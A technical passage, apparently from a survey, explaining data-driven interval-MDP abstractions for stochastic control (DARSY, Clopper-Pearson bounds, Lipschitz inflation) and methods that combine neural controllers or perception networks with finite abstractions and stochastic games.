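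For each pair of cell and action, DARSY samples M successors. The bounds in an interval MDP must hold for every state in the cell, but each sample starts from only one state. The Lipschitz constant L bounds how far the other states' successors can be from the sampled one under the same noise. For example, if a one-dimensional cell is 0.2 wide and the sample starts at its centre, every state in the cell is within 0.1 of the starting point. If L is 1.5, their successors under the same noise are within 0.15 of the sampled successor. DARSY therefore inflates the sampled successor to a ball of radius 0.15, which contains them all.

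It then counts, for each target cell, how many balls lie entirely inside the target and how many touch it. If 600 of 1,000 balls lie inside a target and another 150 straddle its edge, these 1,000 noise values would have taken the agent to the target between 600 and 750 times, whichever state in the starting cell it had occupied.

The counts describe only the noise values that happened to occur. To bound the underlying probabilities, DARSY uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a statistical method from 1934. The lower end is the probability of success at which 600 or more successes in 1,000 trials would occur with probability only β′/2. The upper end is the probability at which 750 or fewer successes would be equally rare. If β′ is 0.05, the interval is [0.569, 0.777]. In general, if M̌ balls lie inside the target and M̂ touch it, the ends are

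P̌ = Beta⁻¹(β′/2; M̌, M − M̌ + 1) and P̂ = Beta⁻¹(1 − β′/2; M̂ + 1, M − M̂),

where Beta⁻¹(γ; a, b) is the γ-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The lower end is 0 if M̌ = 0, and the upper end is 1 if M̂ = M. The samples have to be independent, but the noise can have any distribution.

The statistics remain valid even though the balls are usually larger than the true image of the cell, as Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*. If the designer could count the true images, both counts would follow binomial distributions, and the Clopper-Pearson method would apply directly. Using balls can only lower the first count and raise the second, so the interval can only get wider.

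More samples would narrow the interval in the example towards [0.60, 0.75] but no further, because the remaining width comes from the balls that straddle the edge. Smaller cells would reduce that width but give the designer more cells to sample.

An abstraction can have a million intervals, each wrong with probability at most β′. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities, so DARSY sets β′ to the permitted total β divided by the number of intervals. If β is 0.001 and there are a million intervals, β′ is 10⁻⁹. The interval in the example then widens modestly, to [0.503, 0.827], and all million intervals hold at once with 99.9 per cent confidence.

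Robust dynamic programming then gives a policy and a certified lower bound λ on its probability of satisfying the formula. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples, the policy satisfies the formula with probability at least λ. The probability λ accounts for noise during operation, and β bounds the risk that the samples were misleading. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) explains this kind of confidence as a frequency. If someone repeated the sampling and synthesis endlessly, the bound would be correct in at least a fraction 1 − β of the repetitions.

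### Cells that no sample reaches

Even if no ball touches a cell, the upper bound on the probability of reaching it is above zero. With 10,000 samples and β′ = 10⁻⁹, it is about 0.002. That is harmless for one cell, but the upper bounds for 1,000 such cells add up to more than 1, and the adversary can send the agent to them with certainty.

Gracia and colleagues show how this makes synthesis fail. If the adversary can always send all the probability to cells that still have their starting value of 0, dynamic programming never raises the values. In their test on a simulated unicycle, increasing the number of samples from one million to ten million made almost no difference. Refining the grid eventually makes the results worse, because it gives the adversary more cells to use.

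To fix this, they learned a region that contains nearly all of the noise and used it to bound where the agent can go. DARSY does something similar by sampling in two phases. It uses a small first batch of samples to compute a box around the inflated successors, and takes the cells that intersect this box as the candidate successors. It then uses a second, independent batch to compute the probability intervals for the candidates. DARSY treats any transition out of the candidate set as failure and computes a single upper bound on the combined probability of these transitions.

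This is sound because the second batch is independent of the choice of candidates, and because counting an exit as failure can only lower the computed probability of success. The bound improves because one small upper bound replaces thousands. β is also split among fewer intervals, so each can be slightly narrower.

The two-layer interval MDP, also from Gracia and colleagues' 2024 paper, restricts the adversary further by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks and bounding the probability of reaching each block as well as each cell. In the example with L = 1.5, each ball is 0.3 wide and cannot fit inside a cell of width 0.2, so the lower bound for every such cell is 0. A block of three cells is 0.6 wide and can contain a ball, so its lower bound can be positive. Blocks can also tighten the upper bound on the total probability of a group of cells. If no ball touches any of nine cells, the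 adversary can assign them a total probability of about 0.019 when each cell has a separate bound of about 0.002, but only about 0.002 when they form one block.

Blocks do not remove every impossible distribution. In the example with six cells and five parts of the noise, Gracia and Lahijanian group the cells into blocks 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The adversary must now give cells 5 and 6 a total probability of at least 1/5. But it can still give zero probability to both cells 4 and 5, because they are in different blocks and no block bound applies to the pair. This is impossible in the real system, where the fourth part of the noise always leads to one of those two cells. Set-valued MDPs exclude this distribution, and Gracia and Lahijanian prove that these models are at least as tight as any choice of blocks. DARSY offers only the plain and two-layer interval models.

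### Certified bounds and simulated success

Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on 13 benchmarks, using 10 systems with at most four dimensions. They set β to 0.001 and ran everything on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. The largest abstraction had about 250,000 states. They simulated each policy 1,000 times, and no certified bound exceeded the observed success rate.

| Task | States | Abstraction | Bound, 1,000 samples per pair | Bound, 10,000 samples | Bound, 100,000 samples |
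|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, reach-avoid | 250,501 | plain | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 |
| Vehicle in 3 dimensions, wet-patch task | 127,501 | plain | 0.330 | 0.915 | 0.991 |
| Temperature in 1 dimension, reach-avoid | 1,002 | plain | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Same task | 1,002 | two-layer | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.738 |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise, reach-avoid | 40,201 | plain | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 |
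| Same task | 40,201 | two-layer | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.743 |

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. The car succeeded in every simulated run, even under the policy whose certified bound was 0.055.

The number of samples accounts for most of this gap. Even if no ball ever leaves the candidate set, the upper bound on the probability of leaving is 1 − (β′/2)^(1/M). The MountainCar abstraction has about 32 million transitions, so this bound is roughly 0.025 with 1,000 samples, 0.0025 with 10,000 and 0.00025 with 100,000. The adversary can assign this exit probability at every step. If the car needs about 105 steps to reach the top, these exits alone limit the certified bound to 0.07, 0.77 and 0.97 respectively, close to the reported values. A car that never failed would face the same limits, so the 0.055 is not evidence of a poor policy.

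A policy whose bound is zero can, however, be useless. On the one-dimensional temperature task, the policies from the plain abstraction with 1,000 and 10,000 samples failed in every simulated run. The two-layer policy from 1,000 samples succeeded in 99.6 per cent of runs, although its bound also rounds to zero. This is probably because the maximisation cannot rank actions whose worst-case values are all exactly zero. Tiny positive values are enough to rank the actions, even when they are too small to give a useful guarantee.

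The second layer made a large difference only for this temperature system and the pendulum with Gaussian noise. On most other benchmarks it improved the bound by a few per cent or less, and on a simple point-mass system it lowered the bound from 0.917 to 0.916, because β had to be divided among more intervals. It also made synthesis for MountainCar four to six times slower.

The two systems that benefited are the only ones in the tests with untruncated Gaussian noise, which spreads the successors over many cells. For the pendulum, each state-action pair has on average about 196 possible successors under Gaussian noise and 43 under triangular noise, which is bounded. With 100,000 samples, the plain abstraction certified 0.622 under Gaussian noise and 0.992 under triangular noise.

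If the designer only wants to test a finished policy from one starting state, simulation needs far fewer samples and no Lipschitz constant. By the Clopper-Pearson method, 1,000 successes in 1,000 independent runs give 99.9 per cent confidence that the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.993. By comparison, the largest MountainCar experiment used about 75 billion sampled transitions to certify a probability of 0.974.

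For that effort, the abstraction also produces the policy and gives bounds that hold for all starting cells at once. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the guarantee in their version also holds simultaneously for every policy on the abstraction, so the designer can use the same data to choose the best one without reducing the guarantee's confidence level.

The number of samples the method needs limits where it can be used. DARSY took about 17 minutes to build the largest MountainCar abstraction, but that simulator computes only a few lines of arithmetic per step. A large neural simulator would take much longer, and no physical vehicle could supply 75 billion transitions. In the experiments, every sample started at the centre of a cell, which keeps the balls as small as possible. Badings and colleagues note that the technique also works with a fixed dataset from a real system, but such data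 would rarely be centred and might leave some cells with hardly any samples.

### When the Lipschitz constant is too low

The confidence level 1 − β accounts for the chance of drawing unrepresentative samples, but not for an incorrect Lipschitz constant. If the constant is too low, the balls are too small, and DARSY may count a ball as lying inside a target when some states in the cell would land outside the target. The lower bound can then be too high and the upper bound too low, so the true probabilities may lie outside the interval.

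Suppose a robot starts in a cell 0.2 metres wide and that, from the centre, an action always leaves it 0.3 metres short of a ledge. The designer assumes L is 2, which gives balls of radius 0.2 metres. All 100,000 balls stay clear of the ledge, so with β′ = 10⁻⁹ the certified probability of staying safe for that step is above 0.999. If the true constant is 5, a robot at the edge of the cell can land 0.5 metres from the sampled point and go over the ledge every time. More samples from the centre would only move the false bound closer to 1.

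A Lipschitz constant that is too high is safe but makes the balls larger and the bounds looser. It also creates more transitions that may or may not exist, which complicate requirements on infinite traces. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for linear systems, enough sampled trajectories ensure that every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. Its construction for nonlinear systems relies on a Lipschitz constant and has no such guarantee.

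The Lipschitz constant therefore has to come from a reliable source, and Badings and colleagues suggest expert knowledge or worst-case reasoning about a model with uncertain parameters. For their pendulum, they precomputed a matrix of bounds instead of a single number. For example, the next angle changes by at most 1.15 per unit change in the current angle and 0.1 per unit change in angular velocity. For a neural simulator with known weights and 1-Lipschitz activation functions such as ReLU, the product of the weight matrices' norms is a valid constant, but it is often far too large to be useful.

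Estimating the constant from data avoids the need for such knowledge but weakens the guarantee. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates a related constant, which bounds how fast the probability density of the next state varies with the current state. Its algorithm fits a smooth density to samples, finds the steepest slope in each coordinate, averages each slope over several repetitions and takes the largest average. The estimate converges as the number of samples grows, but with any finite number it can be too low. DARSY's guarantee, by contrast, holds for finite samples provided its constant is valid.

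Simulation can partly check the certified bound. If a policy succeeds much less often than the bound, something is wrong, and an incorrect Lipschitz constant is an obvious possible cause. But passing a simulation test from one starting state checks only the cells visited during that test.

### How the method came to need less knowledge

Gracia and colleagues' 2024 method is for designers who know the equations of motion but not the distribution of the noise. These designers must supply samples of the noise itself, which is difficult if they can observe only the states before and after each step.

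In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) replaced the equations with samples and a Lipschitz constant. Their method required the noise to be additive, and the designer had to be able to sample the noise and the noise-free dynamics separately. They also used Clopper-Pearson intervals instead of an older statistical technique, the scenario approach, which raised the certified bound on a car-parking task from 0.490 to 0.572 with 10,000 noise samples. With 1,000 samples, the bound was 0.016. They acknowledged that the amount of data required limits the method to systems with few state variables.

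*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds the abstraction using only records of a state, an action and the noisy next state, together with a Lipschitz constant. The noise no longer has to be additive, and the guarantees cover both finite and infinite horizons. The inflated successors in DARSY come from this work.

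The method needed a lot of data to build even a small abstraction. For another car-parking task, building an interval MDP with 144 states took 200 million samples and 72 minutes. Using one ball radius for each whole cell gave vacuous bounds, so the method divided each cell into four or nine pieces, computed intervals for each piece and then combined them. The policy could also choose a different input in each piece.

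DARSY is a general tool for co-safe LTL that combines this construction with the two-layer model and two-phase sampling. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the data-driven abstractions it reviews for stochastic systems are all finite. It suggests learning simpler continuous models instead, with guarantees that carry over to the original system.

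Nazeri and colleagues' factored method, published in the same month as DARSY, keeps the finite model but estimates the probabilities one coordinate at a time, much as Mathiesen and colleagues do for known dynamics. A ball then only has to fit inside an interval on one axis rather than a whole cell, so it fits more often. With ten intervals on each of four axes, the method stores 1/250 as many bounds as a plain interval MDP.

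In experiments on systems with up to four dimensions, Nazeri and colleagues improved certified bounds by up to 25 percentage points over their plain 2025 method and used up to 23 times less memory. The method also handles all omega-regular requirements, but the noise must be independent across coordinates. A gust that both pushes a vehicle sideways and turns it would break this assumption, unless a change of coordinates separates the two effects.

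## Combining trained neural controllers with finite abstractions

A finite abstraction records where every action leads from every cell, but the finished policy uses only one action in each product state, so most of the computation goes into actions that the agent never takes. Training a network, by reinforcement learning or by imitating an expert, can find good actions without examining all the others, but it doesn't prove that they satisfy the requirement. Several research groups have therefore combined the two approaches, using a network to search for actions and a finite model to prove that the requirement is met.

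Checking a policy is usually much easier than finding one, so it makes sense to have a neural network suggest policies and to check them on a finite model. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* that fixing the policy leaves a model without choices, called a Markov chain, and that model checkers can handle chains with billions of states. A bad suggestion from the network then only wastes time, as long as the finite model is accurate and the agent executes exactly the policy that the designer checked. Some methods discard the network and execute a table, while others keep the network and have to extend the proof to it. Engineers can also avoid the finite model by training a network together with a certificate.

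### A network that narrows the search

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *NNSynth*, used a network to choose the actions worth abstracting. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Train a network on an expert's trajectories, or by reinforcement learning, to output an action for each state.
2. Evaluate the network at the centre of each cell to get a suggested action.
3. Add the actions close to the suggestion, up to a fixed distance in each coordinate.
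4. Compute transition probabilities for these actions only, and run dynamic programming.
5. If the average probability of success is too low, train the network to imitate the policy just found, train it further on the expert's data, and return to step 2.

The agent executes the table from step 4, so the network only guides the search. Sun and Shoukry compared NNSynth with AMYTISS, an abstraction tool for stochastic systems, on three benchmarks.

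| System and requirement | Cell-action pairs in the full abstraction | NNSynth | AMYTISS | Speed-up | Average probability with NNSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 2 dimensions, reach-avoid | 705,600 | 49 s | 108 s | 2 times | 0.96 |
| Room temperatures, 5 dimensions, safety | 3.4 million | 319 s | 34,640 s | 108 times | 0.95 |
| Road traffic, 5 dimensions, safety | 125 million | 368 s | 23,100 s | 62 times | 0.80 |

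Sun and Shoukry report speed-ups of 50 to 100 times, based on two five-dimensional systems and a comparison with one other tool, AMYTISS. AMYTISS is designed for parallel hardware, but both tools ran on one processor core. NNSynth's smaller set of actions explains only part of the speed-up. For the room temperatures, it considered 49 actions per cell instead of 441, which should make it about nine times faster if the work is proportional to the number of actions. The rest of the 108-fold speed-up must come from something else, such as differences between the two implementations.

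The network was not a good policy by itself. With only four actions per cell around its suggestions, the robot's average probability of success was 0.55. It rose to 0.81 with 16 actions, 0.90 with 49 and 0.96 with 100. Alternating training with synthesis also helped. In a separate test, 250 rounds of uninterrupted training produced a policy with a 0.54 probability of success. When Sun and Shoukry divided the same amount of training into five stages, with synthesis after each, the probability reached 0.90.

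These probabilities are for the abstraction, which treats every state in a cell as if it were at the centre. To extend them to the continuous system, Sun and Shoukry use a theorem that bounds the difference between the two by

λ · H · A · L,

where λ is the width of a cell, H is the number of steps, A is the volume of the state space, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the density of the next state. In principle, NNSynth should stop only when the average probability exceeds the target by this margin. For the robot, λ is 0.5, H is 16, A is 400, and the Gaussian noise gives an L of about 0.15. The margin is therefore about 480, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 150 billion cells. The robot's 0.96 is thus an estimate rather than a certified lower bound. It is also an average over the starting cells, so the robot could do much worse from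 some of them.

The problem comes from the error bound rather than from using a network. Removing actions from an interval MDP can lower the best worst-case probability, but it cannot make the lower bound false. A designer could therefore use a network to choose the actions, compute intervals for those actions only, and still obtain a certified lower bound.

If the loop fails to reach its target after a set number of rounds, NNSynth returns its latest policy and the probability computed for that policy. The target may still be achievable, because better actions may lie outside the neighbourhoods that the network suggested.

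### Networks that the agent can execute

Even when a finite abstraction can be computed, it may be too large to store. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) addresses this problem for systems with bounded disturbances, where the policy has to succeed under every disturbance within the bounds. The abstraction of such a system lists the cells that the system might reach from each cell under each action, without giving their probabilities. For a five-dimensional car model, this list took 364 GB, but the researchers' machines had 100 GB of memory.

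They trained a small network to reproduce the list. Given a cell and an action, it outputs the centre and radius of a box around the reachable cells. They then ran the trained network on every cell and action, recorded its largest errors in the centre and in the radius, and added the sum of the two to every predicted radius. In one dimension, suppose the true box runs from 1.70 to 2.30, the network predicts 1.73 to 2.31, and the largest errors are 0.03 in the centre and 0.02 in the radius. The enlarged box runs from 1.68 to 2.36 and contains the true one. The compressed list may include transitions that the original lacks, but it never omits one, so a policy that succeeds on the compressed list also succeeds on the original abstraction.

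A single bad prediction enlarges every box. To avoid this, Majumdar and colleagues built a second version in which the network predicts the grid positions of each box's corners. If a predicted box misses a reachable cell, they store the correct transitions in a table of exceptions.

| System | Original list | Networks predicting centre and radius | Extra transitions | Networks predicting corners | Extra transitions |
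|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 3 dimensions | 135 MB | 0.49 MB | 71% | 19 MB | 0.004% |
| Car, 4 dimensions | 5.6 GB | 0.49 MB | 42% | 24 MB | 0.03% |
| Car, 5 dimensions | 364 GB | 0.49 MB | 53% | 33 MB | 0.003% |
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 23 MB | 0.49 MB | 65% | 21 MB | 0% |

Each extra transition adds an outcome that the policy has to handle, so a policy may satisfy the requirement from fewer cells. For the larger cars, the corner version avoids almost all of the extra transitions and still uses a tiny fraction of the original memory, but for the pendulum it saves hardly any memory.

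Synthesis works backwards from the goal and needs two networks, one for the forward dynamics and one for the backward dynamics. The procedure uses the backward network to find cells from which the car might reach the current set of winning cells. It then uses the forward network to check whether some action from each of these candidates leads only to winning cells. It adds the cells that pass to the winning set and repeats until it finds no more. Saving memory this way takes a lot of time. With the centre-and-radius version, compressing the five-dimensional car's abstraction took about 50 hours on a cluster, and synthesis took another five. Majumdar and colleagues tested only reach-avoid requirements, but explain that the same operations support synthesis for other LTL requirements.

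The finished policy can be too large for a vehicle's onboard computer, so Majumdar and colleagues also compress it into a neural network. The policy often allows several actions in a cell, which complicates the training. For example, if an obstacle lies straight ahead and the valid steering inputs are −3, −2, 2 and 3, a network trained to predict one number might settle on their average, 0, and steer the car into the obstacle. They instead train the network to score every action, and the car takes the highest-scoring one. They then check the network's choice in every winning cell and store valid actions for the cells where that choice is invalid.

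For the five-dimensional car, the network chose an invalid action in only 0.45 per cent of cells. Majumdar and colleagues report that the policy shrank from 47 GB to 1.5 MB, but the smaller figure appears to cover only the network. Storing the exceptional cells would add about 200 MB if each needed as much space as the average cell did originally, and less if only one valid action were kept for each.

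This proof covers a network that the agent executes, which is rare. It is possible because the controller rounds the car's state to a cell before passing it to the network. The network therefore receives only finitely many inputs, so the researchers can test them all in advance, and poor generalisation cannot arise. A badly trained network leads to more exceptions or more extra transitions, but the result stays sound. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the original abstraction. In these experiments, Majumdar and colleagues built the abstractions from sampled trajectories, so the abstractions are correct only with a certain confidence.

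Rounding the state also means that the action cannot vary within a cell. In *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, Sun and Shoukry (2022) kept networks that respond to the exact state, but constrained their training so that a finite model could still describe them. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and, in each region, computes the action u from the state x with one linear formula, u = Kx + b. Sun and Shoukry divide the possible values of K and b into boxes, as they divide the state space into cells. They train a separate small network for a given cell and box, and require the network's K and b to lie in that box everywhere in the cell.

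Ordinary training does not enforce this constraint, so an added projection step adjusts only the weights of the network's last layer. Changing these weights does not move the network's regions, and K and b depend linearly on the weights. The constraint therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities, and a linear program finds weights that satisfy them while minimising a bound on the change in the network's output. Listing the regions is the slow part, but it is manageable because each network is tiny.

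All this can happen before anyone knows the task. When the designer supplies the formula, the map and the robot's exact dynamics, the planner builds a finite MDP whose states are cells and whose actions are boxes of K and b. It forms the product of this MDP and the formula's automaton, then uses dynamic programming to choose a box for each cell, automaton state and time step. The robot then runs the network trained for that cell and box. The automaton state helps select the network, which gives the planner the memory the formula requires.

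By the theorem for this case, the probability that the continuous robot satisfies the formula when the networks control it differs from the value V computed on the finite MDP by at most H · Z · Δ. H is the number of steps, Z is the number of automaton states, and Δ is an error per step that shrinks as the cells and boxes get smaller. If V is below the required probability, the planner halves the width of the cells and boxes and tries again.

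A useful guarantee needs a very small Δ. For a reach-avoid formula, which needs three automaton states ("undecided", "accepted" and "failed"), keeping the total error below 0.05 over 35 steps requires Δ below 0.0005. Less noise makes this harder, because the probability of landing in a given place then changes more sharply with the state. Sun and Shoukry judged their experiments by the robots' trajectories, which show that the planner works but not that the bound is tight enough to be useful.

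In simulation, they trained 658 networks on one map, each with a single hidden layer of six neurons, in about 39 minutes. They then gave the planner five new maps. On one of these, the robot's route took 35 steps and needed 28 networks that were not in the library. The planner created them in 10.5 seconds by retraining the most similar existing networks. The robot reached the goal safely on all five maps.

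The researchers also compared the planner with PEARL, a reinforcement learning method designed to adapt to new tasks, on a small robotic car. The new maps required a different kind of route past the obstacles from any in training. PEARL's trajectories were unsafe on all three new maps, even after it had collected 100 trajectories on each, while the planner's were safe. This is good evidence for choosing among local networks instead of adapting a single large one, although the planner also had the advantage that it could compute a new route from the map.

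Sun and Shoukry also ran the planner's finite-model computations on a simple system with up to ten dimensions. The ten-dimensional case took about 34 minutes, but it divided each dimension into only three parts (59,049 cells in total), compared with 18 in the two-dimensional case. The error bound grows with cell width, so this test shows that the computation can finish in ten dimensions but does not show that the resulting guarantee is useful.

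### Finite models extracted from trained policies

The methods above assume that the agent knows its own state. Carr and colleagues modelled agents that do not, using a finite partially observable MDP whose probabilities the designer knows. In their main examples, a robot on a grid can see only nearby obstacles. The best action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general.

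A recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, is trained to choose actions from the sequence of observations. To produce the training data, the MDP is first solved as though the agent could see everything, which is an easier problem. Paths are then sampled under that solution, and the states on each path are replaced with the observations the agent would have made. The network learns to predict the actions from these observations.

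Model checkers cannot analyse the recurrent network's memory directly, so Carr and colleagues extract a finite policy from the network. In the simplest version, they query the network for each observation and record the probability it gives each action. For policies with memory, they add a small number of memory states and specify by hand how the memory changes, for example, by moving to the next state whenever an observation repeats. The network learns only which action to take for each observation and memory state.

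A model checker computes the exact probability that the extracted policy satisfies the formula. If the probability is too low, it returns a counterexample, which is a set of states with a high risk of violating the requirement, together with the decisions that lead to them. A linear program adjusts the action probabilities for the observations involved. The researchers then sample new paths from the critical states and retrain the network on them. Each adjustment is local and may not improve the policy as a whole, so the model checker must check each new version.

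Carr and colleagues compared their method with PRISM-POMDP, which approximates the agent's possible beliefs about its state, on a task of reaching a goal past a moving obstacle. On a grid of size 4, PRISM-POMDP found a policy with success probability 0.93 in 17 minutes. The recurrent network produced a memoryless policy with probability 0.82 in 23 seconds, and two memory states raised this to 0.91 in 47 seconds. PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory on a grid of size 5, while the network-based method reached 0.95 in seven hours on a grid of size 30, which has about four million states. For the largest grids, they trained the network on data from a grid of size 10. This did not weaken the guarantee, because the model checker was run on the full-sized model.

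More memory did not always help. On the grid of size 10, the probability was 0.85 with four memory states but 0.81 with eight. In a benchmark called RockSample, the agent can check a rock before deciding what to do with it, but Carr and colleagues found that this action never appeared in the training data. A policy that already observes the full state gains nothing by gathering information, so a network that imitates it does not learn to gather it.

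Carr and colleagues make clear that the proof covers the extracted policy, not the recurrent network. An engineer who installed the network itself would lose the guarantee. If the loop reaches its limit without meeting the requirement, the designer has a policy with a known probability of success but does not know whether a better one exists.

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) describes a 2020 method by Carr, Jansen and Topcu that replaces the hand-written memory rule with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder divides the neural controller's internal memory into discrete states, but the method still needs a discrete environment. Delgrange and colleagues used an autoencoder to learn the finite model itself, starting from a policy trained by reinforcement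 learning in an unknown continuous environment.

One approach fits a variational autoencoder to recorded runs of the trained policy. Training produces a small "latent" MDP with discrete states and actions, a map φ from real states to latent states, and a map from latent actions back to real ones. It also produces a distilled policy, a simplified version of the original that works on the latent states. To act in the real environment, the agent converts its state with φ, applies the distilled policy, and converts the chosen action back. Standard model checkers can analyse the distilled policy on the latent MDP.

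The guarantee depends on how closely the latent MDP matches the environment. Each state and action give two distributions over the next latent state, one from taking a real step and applying φ, and the other from the latent MDP. Delgrange and colleagues measure the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of latent states. They average this distance over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows the distilled policy. They can estimate this average, L_P, from samples with a stated confidence. They use it to bound how far the environment and the latent MDP differ in discounted reward and in the discounted probability of reaching a goal, with or without a safety constraint. Discounting multiplies the value of success by a factor γ below 1 for every step it takes.

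A short calculation shows how such bounds behave. Let D be the average gap between the discounted probabilities of reaching the goal in the environment and in the latent MDP. In one step, the models' disagreement about the next state adds at most L_P to the gap, and the gap that remains from the next state onwards is D on average. Therefore

D ≤ γ(D + L_P), which gives D ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.99 and L_P is 0.001, D is at most about 0.1. As γ approaches 1, the discounted probability approaches the ordinary probability of success, but the bound grows without limit. The average gap can also be small even if the gap in a particular state is large. If the agent spends only one step in 100 in some state, the latent MDP could be completely wrong about the chance of success from there and still have an average gap of 0.01. This matters for safety because a well-trained policy often seldom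 visits dangerous states.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) reports that the variational autoencoder in the 2021 method needed many training steps and careful tuning, and replaces it with an autoencoder based on the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The new method distilled policies up to 10 times faster and generally gave better abstractions. The distilled policies performed as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

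If the estimated error is too large, the designer must train a new latent model or accept a weak bound. The bound applies to the distilled policy, so the agent must run that policy with the learned maps instead of the original network trained by reinforcement learning.

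## Agents that perceive through neural networks, alone and in games

Many autonomous systems use a neural network only to perceive. The network receives a camera image or a position and returns one label, called a percept, from a finite set, such as "grid cell (2, 3)" or "pedestrian likely to cross". An ordinary program then uses the percept and a small amount of memory to choose an action. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic because they combine a neural network with explicit rules.

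This design helps synthesis because a classifier with finitely many outputs divides the continuous world into regions, each with a single percept. A planner can compute and use these regions instead of laying a grid over the state space. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford, with Gethin Norman and David Parker, has developed this idea since 2022. They began with games, which suit situations such as a vehicle sharing the road with drivers whose choices follow no known probabilities.

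### A game with neural perception

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, define a game in which two agents act in a shared environment. The environment's state s_E is a vector of real numbers. Agent i has:

- a finite set of local states, which serve as its memory;
- a finite set of percepts, and a neural classifier obsᵢ that computes the current percept from s_E and the agents' local states;
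- a finite set of actions, some of which are available for each combination of local state and percept;
- a function δᵢ that gives the probability of each next local state, based on the agent's current local state, its percept and both agents' actions.

In each round, the agents choose actions a₁ and a₂ simultaneously. Their local states change at random according to δ₁ and δ₂, and the environment moves to δ_E(s_E, a₁, a₂). The classifiers then compute new percepts from the new states.

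The running example has a red and a blue vehicle in a square four units wide with two parking spots. The classifier maps each position to one of 16 grid cells. A vehicle can move half a unit up, down, left or right, and it can park if its percept places it at a spot. The red vehicle's local state records which spot it wants. If it perceives that the blue vehicle is closer to that spot and both are heading there, it picks one of the two spots, each with probability 0.5.

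The red vehicle earns 1,000 when it perceives that it has reached its spot and 500 if it perceives the blue vehicle in the same cell at that moment. If the two share a perceived cell anywhere else, the red vehicle loses 1,000. The game is zero-sum, so the blue vehicle tries to minimise the red vehicle's total reward. A reward received after k steps is multiplied by 0.6ᵏ.

The synthesis algorithm assumes that both agents have full observation, so their strategies can use the exact continuous state. The classifier therefore doesn't limit what an agent knows, and matters only because its percepts determine the rewards, the available actions and the changes of local state. Percepts and rewards must also be piecewise constant, taking one value throughout each of finitely many regions.

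The environment's motion has to preserve this structure. For any finite division of the state space, there must be a second finite division whose regions each move entirely into one region of the first. Moving by a fixed distance satisfies this. The basic model has a deterministic environment, and the results extend to environments with finitely many random outcomes per step. They do not cover Gaussian noise, which Adams and colleagues allow in their neural dynamics, because the next state could then be anywhere.

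### Value iteration on regions

The algorithm starts from the pre-image of each percept, which is the set of states that the classifier maps to it. A ReLU network is linear for each pattern of active and inactive units, so one class scores higher than another where a linear inequality holds. Each pre-image is therefore a union of polygons or, in more dimensions, polytopes.

When a network with 14 hidden units takes a position in the plane as input, each unit switches on or off along a line. Fourteen lines divide a plane into at most 106 pieces, so at most 106 of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible on/off patterns can occur. The pre-image of one such network for the parking square has 62 polygons.

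Yan and colleagues then repeat the following steps.

1. Start with regions on which all percepts and rewards are constant, and set the value function V to 0.
2. Split each region until, for every pair of actions, all its states move into the same regions of the current value function.
3. Pick any one state from each new region, compute its updated value, and assign this value to the whole region.
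4. Stop when the values change by less than a threshold ε. Otherwise return to step 2.

The update in step 3 is

V′(s) = max_{u₁} min_{u₂} Σ u₁(a₁) · u₂(a₂) · [r(s, a₁, a₂) + β · Σ P(s, a₁, a₂, s′) · V(s′)],

where u₁ and u₂ are probability distributions over the agents' actions, r is the reward, P is the transition probability, and β is the discount factor. The outer sum runs over all pairs of actions and the inner sum over the possible next states. This is a matrix game, a one-round game that a linear program can solve.

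Suppose the red vehicle can head for the left or the right spot while the blue vehicle chooses one to block. A blocked spot is worth 0, an open left spot 0.9 and an open right spot 0.6. If the red vehicle always makes the same choice, the blue vehicle blocks that spot and the value is 0. If the red vehicle goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6, its expected value is 0.36 whichever spot the blue vehicle blocks. Strategies in these games therefore need randomness, whereas deterministic policies are enough in an MDP.

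A one-dimensional example illustrates step 2. An agent moves right by 1 at a time in a corridor from 0 to 4, and the classifier reports "goal" from 3.1 onwards. The states that reach the goal in one move start at 2.1, so the next split is there. Later rounds add splits at 1.1 and 0.1. Because the splits follow the classifier's boundary, all states in a region have the same value, and one state can stand for the rest. A grid with lines at whole numbers would have cells containing both states that reach the goal and states that just miss it, so the planner would need probability intervals to cover both.

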